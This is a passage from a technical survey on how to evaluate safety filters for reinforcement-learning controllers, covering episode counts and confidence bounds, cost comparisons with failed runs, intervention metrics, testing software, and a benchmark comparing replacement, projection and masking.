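If 5% of starting states lie outside the maximal safe set, even a perfect filter can keep at most 95% of runs safe. But drawing starts from the learned filter's own safe set lets an overcautious filter exclude the difficult ones. When researchers can't compute the maximal safe set, they can at least report how many starts led to failure under every method they tested.

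Validation has to cover needless restrictions as well as missed dangers. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* reports a cart-pole test of a filter trained without the loss term that discourages unnecessary corrections. The filter still worked, but the controller did its task less well, which a count of failures alone would not have shown.

### How many episodes are enough?

If a controller fails in a share p of episodes, and the episodes are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence makes this chance 5%:

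(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

With no failures in 100 episodes, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. Zhang and colleagues ran 4,096 episodes for each controller in their humanoid test, and with no failures in that many, the upper limit is about 0.07%. To support a claim of less than one failure in a thousand, researchers need about 3,000 episodes without a failure. Tayal and colleagues report that filtered MPPI was safe in 100% of runs but do not state how many runs they made, so readers cannot calculate this limit.

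Comparing two controllers also takes many episodes. Suppose one controller fails in three of 100 episodes and the other in none of 100. If both were equally safe, three failures would all come from the same controller about one time in four.

These calculations apply to one trained network. The same method may produce a worse network in another training run, so researchers should also repeat the training and report how much the results vary.

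### Comparing costs when some runs fail

Many papers average the cost over safe runs only, which can make an unsafe controller look efficient. Suppose half of the starts are easy and half are hard, and a safe run costs 10 from an easy start and 20 from a hard one. An unsafe controller completes safe runs only from the easy starts, so its average cost on safe runs is 10. A filtered controller completes safe runs from all the starts, so its average is 15. The filter seems to raise the cost by 50%, although the two controllers have the same cost from every start where both are safe.

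Comparing costs only on the starts that both controllers survive removes this error, but it also leaves out the hard starts, where the filter prevented failure. Averaging over all episodes includes those starts but requires assigning a cost F to each failure. The reckless controller then averages (10 + F)/2, which is below 15 only if F is less than 20. Researchers should state F and also report the cost on the starts that both controllers survive.

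F also matters when a collision ends the episode early. If each second adds 1 to a run's penalty, a controller that crashes after three seconds gets a total of 3, while one that reaches the goal in ten seconds gets 10. Without an extra penalty for the crash, failing quickly improves the average.

### Safety and task success

A safety rate is not very informative without a success rate. *ParallelCBF* (Ma, Yang and Lu, 2026) tested a simulated drone with a CBF filter in 200 episodes. The drone never hit an obstacle, but it never reached its goal either, because it flew out of the arena every time.

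The safety result is also weaker than it looks. Half of the episodes had no obstacle, and the other 100 are too few to rule out a collision rate of about 3%. Ma and colleagues argue that such an incompetent policy tests a filter harder than a good one would. But they don't report a run without the filter, so readers cannot tell whether it prevented any collisions.

One evaluation program at first reported a collision in every episode because it counted leaving the arena as a collision. The corrected version records success, collision, leaving the arena and running out of time separately. Other researchers could usefully do the same, since a single "failure" label does not distinguish a crash from a deadlock.

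### How much does the filter intervene?

Two numbers describe a filter's interventions:

frequency = steps with a correction / all steps
average size = sum of ‖u − u_nom‖ over all steps / all steps

If an action combines different units, such as acceleration and steering rate, researchers should first divide each part by its permitted range. A filter can do well on one measure and badly on the other, as Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' smoother drone filter did.

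Researchers can also measure how much a filter would correct a policy without applying the corrections. For their intersection policies, Xu and Alrifaee calculated the correction that a CBF filter would make at every step and recorded its size, but the vehicles carried out the original actions. They call this measure the *CBF activation degree*.

Their own training method uses the CBF condition as a reward. It calculates a number ψ that is negative when the vehicles' actions violate the condition, and adds

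−min{ max{ −ψ/c, 0 }, 1 }

where c sets how large a violation earns the full penalty. With c = 0.2 and ψ = −0.05, for example, the penalty is −0.25. At the settings with the highest total reward, the activation degree was 1.3% for this method, 1.9% for the time-to-collision reward and 10.0% for the distance reward.

The measure puts policies on a common scale even if none of them normally runs with a filter. However, the CBF method was trained on much the same condition that the test used, which gives it an advantage. The states also come from unfiltered driving, and a working filter would change where the vehicles go, so it might have to intervene more or less often. Xu and Alrifaee did not run any policy with the filter, so the results do not show how a filtered controller would have compared.

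The total reward cannot replace a safety rate either. It adds 1 for each vehicle that reaches its exit, subtracts 1 for each collision, and subtracts a penalty for uncomfortable driving. Apart from comfort, ten exits and two collisions score the same as eight exits and no collisions.

A fair comparison should report both the computing time per decision and the preparation time. The time per decision should include the slowest decisions, since a filter that is usually fast can still miss a deadline. The preparation time should include training the filter, computing any safe set and tuning the settings. Researchers should measure both times on the same computer for every method.

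### Software for running the tests

Safety Gymnasium provides simulated tasks and standard measures for constrained reinforcement learning. Oh and colleagues built their filtered policies to run directly in it and suggest them as a baseline for new methods. Ma and colleagues write that Safety Gymnasium and its companion library OmniSafe mainly treat safety as a limit on cost and do not supply CBF filters that block actions outright. Ma and colleagues also describe safe-control-gym as closer to control engineering, with classical controllers and some CBF examples, but without support for training in many simulations at once.

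The ParallelCBF package defines a common interface for filters. A filter receives the observation, the proposed action and the information needed to judge safety, and returns the corrected action with its barrier values. Researchers can therefore change the policy and keep the same filter, as the control runs require.

The package can also store a test plan before training begins. It calculates a code from the plan, and the code changes if anyone edits the plan, so researchers cannot lower a pass mark later without leaving a trace. Ma and colleagues required success in at least 85% of episodes. Their first policy missed that mark, and the software stopped the rest of the training. A larger network then imitated the recorded flights about ten times more accurately, but this was the policy that left the arena in all 200 episodes. A bug had also disabled an overfitting check during its training,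 so a stored plan helps only if the software enforces it correctly.

The first release is useful for organising a comparison, but it is not yet a demanding benchmark because it includes only a two-dimensional test world with one round obstacle.

### A benchmark of replacement, projection and masking

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compares three ways to keep a policy's actions safe during training. *Replacement* swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, as a switching filter does. *Projection* picks the safe action closest to the one the policy proposed, as a CBF-QP does. *Masking* lets the policy choose only from safe actions.

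For continuous actions, the masking method rescales the policy's full range to fit the safe range. If accelerations from −1 to 1 m/s² are possible but only those from −0.4 to 0.4 are safe, a proposal of 1 becomes 0.4 and a proposal of 0.5 becomes 0.2. Different proposals still lead to different actions. But the method requires the safe range to have the same centre as the full range. If every acceleration from −1 to 0.4 were safe, it would still allow only −0.4 to 0.4, which rules out hard braking.

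Krasowski and colleagues used the same safe set for all three methods, which they calculated from a model with bounded disturbances. The main task was to stabilise a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane and has six state variables. The researchers trained policies with five algorithms and ten random seeds for each.

The table shows results for four of the algorithms, without a penalty for corrections. Each cell gives the average reward in test episodes, where closer to zero is better. For replacement and projection, each cell also gives, after the reward, the share of steps in which the filter changed the action. Replacement here means substituting a random safe action. DQN is a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network.

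| Algorithm | Replacement | Projection | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.39 / 23% | −0.31 / 47% | −0.43 |
| PPO, discrete actions | −0.13 / 2% | −0.34 / 46% | −0.25 |
| TD3 | −0.19 / 12% | −0.25 / 26% | −0.16 |
| DQN | −0.05 / 0% | −0.09 / 12% | −0.15 |

The table omits the intervention rate for masking. Krasowski and colleagues define that rate as the size of the safe action set relative to its size at the quadrotor's resting point, so it cannot be compared with a share of corrected steps.

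Replacement, projection and masking never broke a safety constraint. Replacement earned the most reward on average, but the ranking depended on the algorithm. Masking was best with TD3 and worst with continuous PPO. Adding a penalty for corrections could also change the ranking. With continuous PPO, the penalty raised replacement's reward from −0.39 to −0.28 and lowered projection's from −0.31 to −0.33, putting replacement ahead of projection.

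Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection unless a suitable CBF or predictive controller already exists. In their experience, small numerical errors can leave the optimisation without a solution. Projection also tends to leave the system with few safe actions at the next step, because it always picks an action on the boundary of what is allowed.

The unfiltered runs show which tests were informative. Without a filter, TD3 scored −0.90 on the quadrotor and was almost always outside the safety limits, so there was much for the filters to correct. Discrete PPO scored −0.11 without a filter and had no violations in testing, which left little for a filter to improve. On a simpler pendulum task, TD3 scored −0.07 both without a filter and with each of the three methods, so that test could not distinguish them.

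The benchmark covers only policies trained with their safety method in place, so it does not show which method works best when engineers add a filter to a finished controller.

Newer results make the case against projection less clear. Projection worked well with a suitable penalty in tests by Markgraf and colleagues, three of whom co-wrote the earlier benchmark, but the tests did not include replacement or masking. Kim and Kim's quadratic program also did better than a switching filter, although they tried only one switching threshold.
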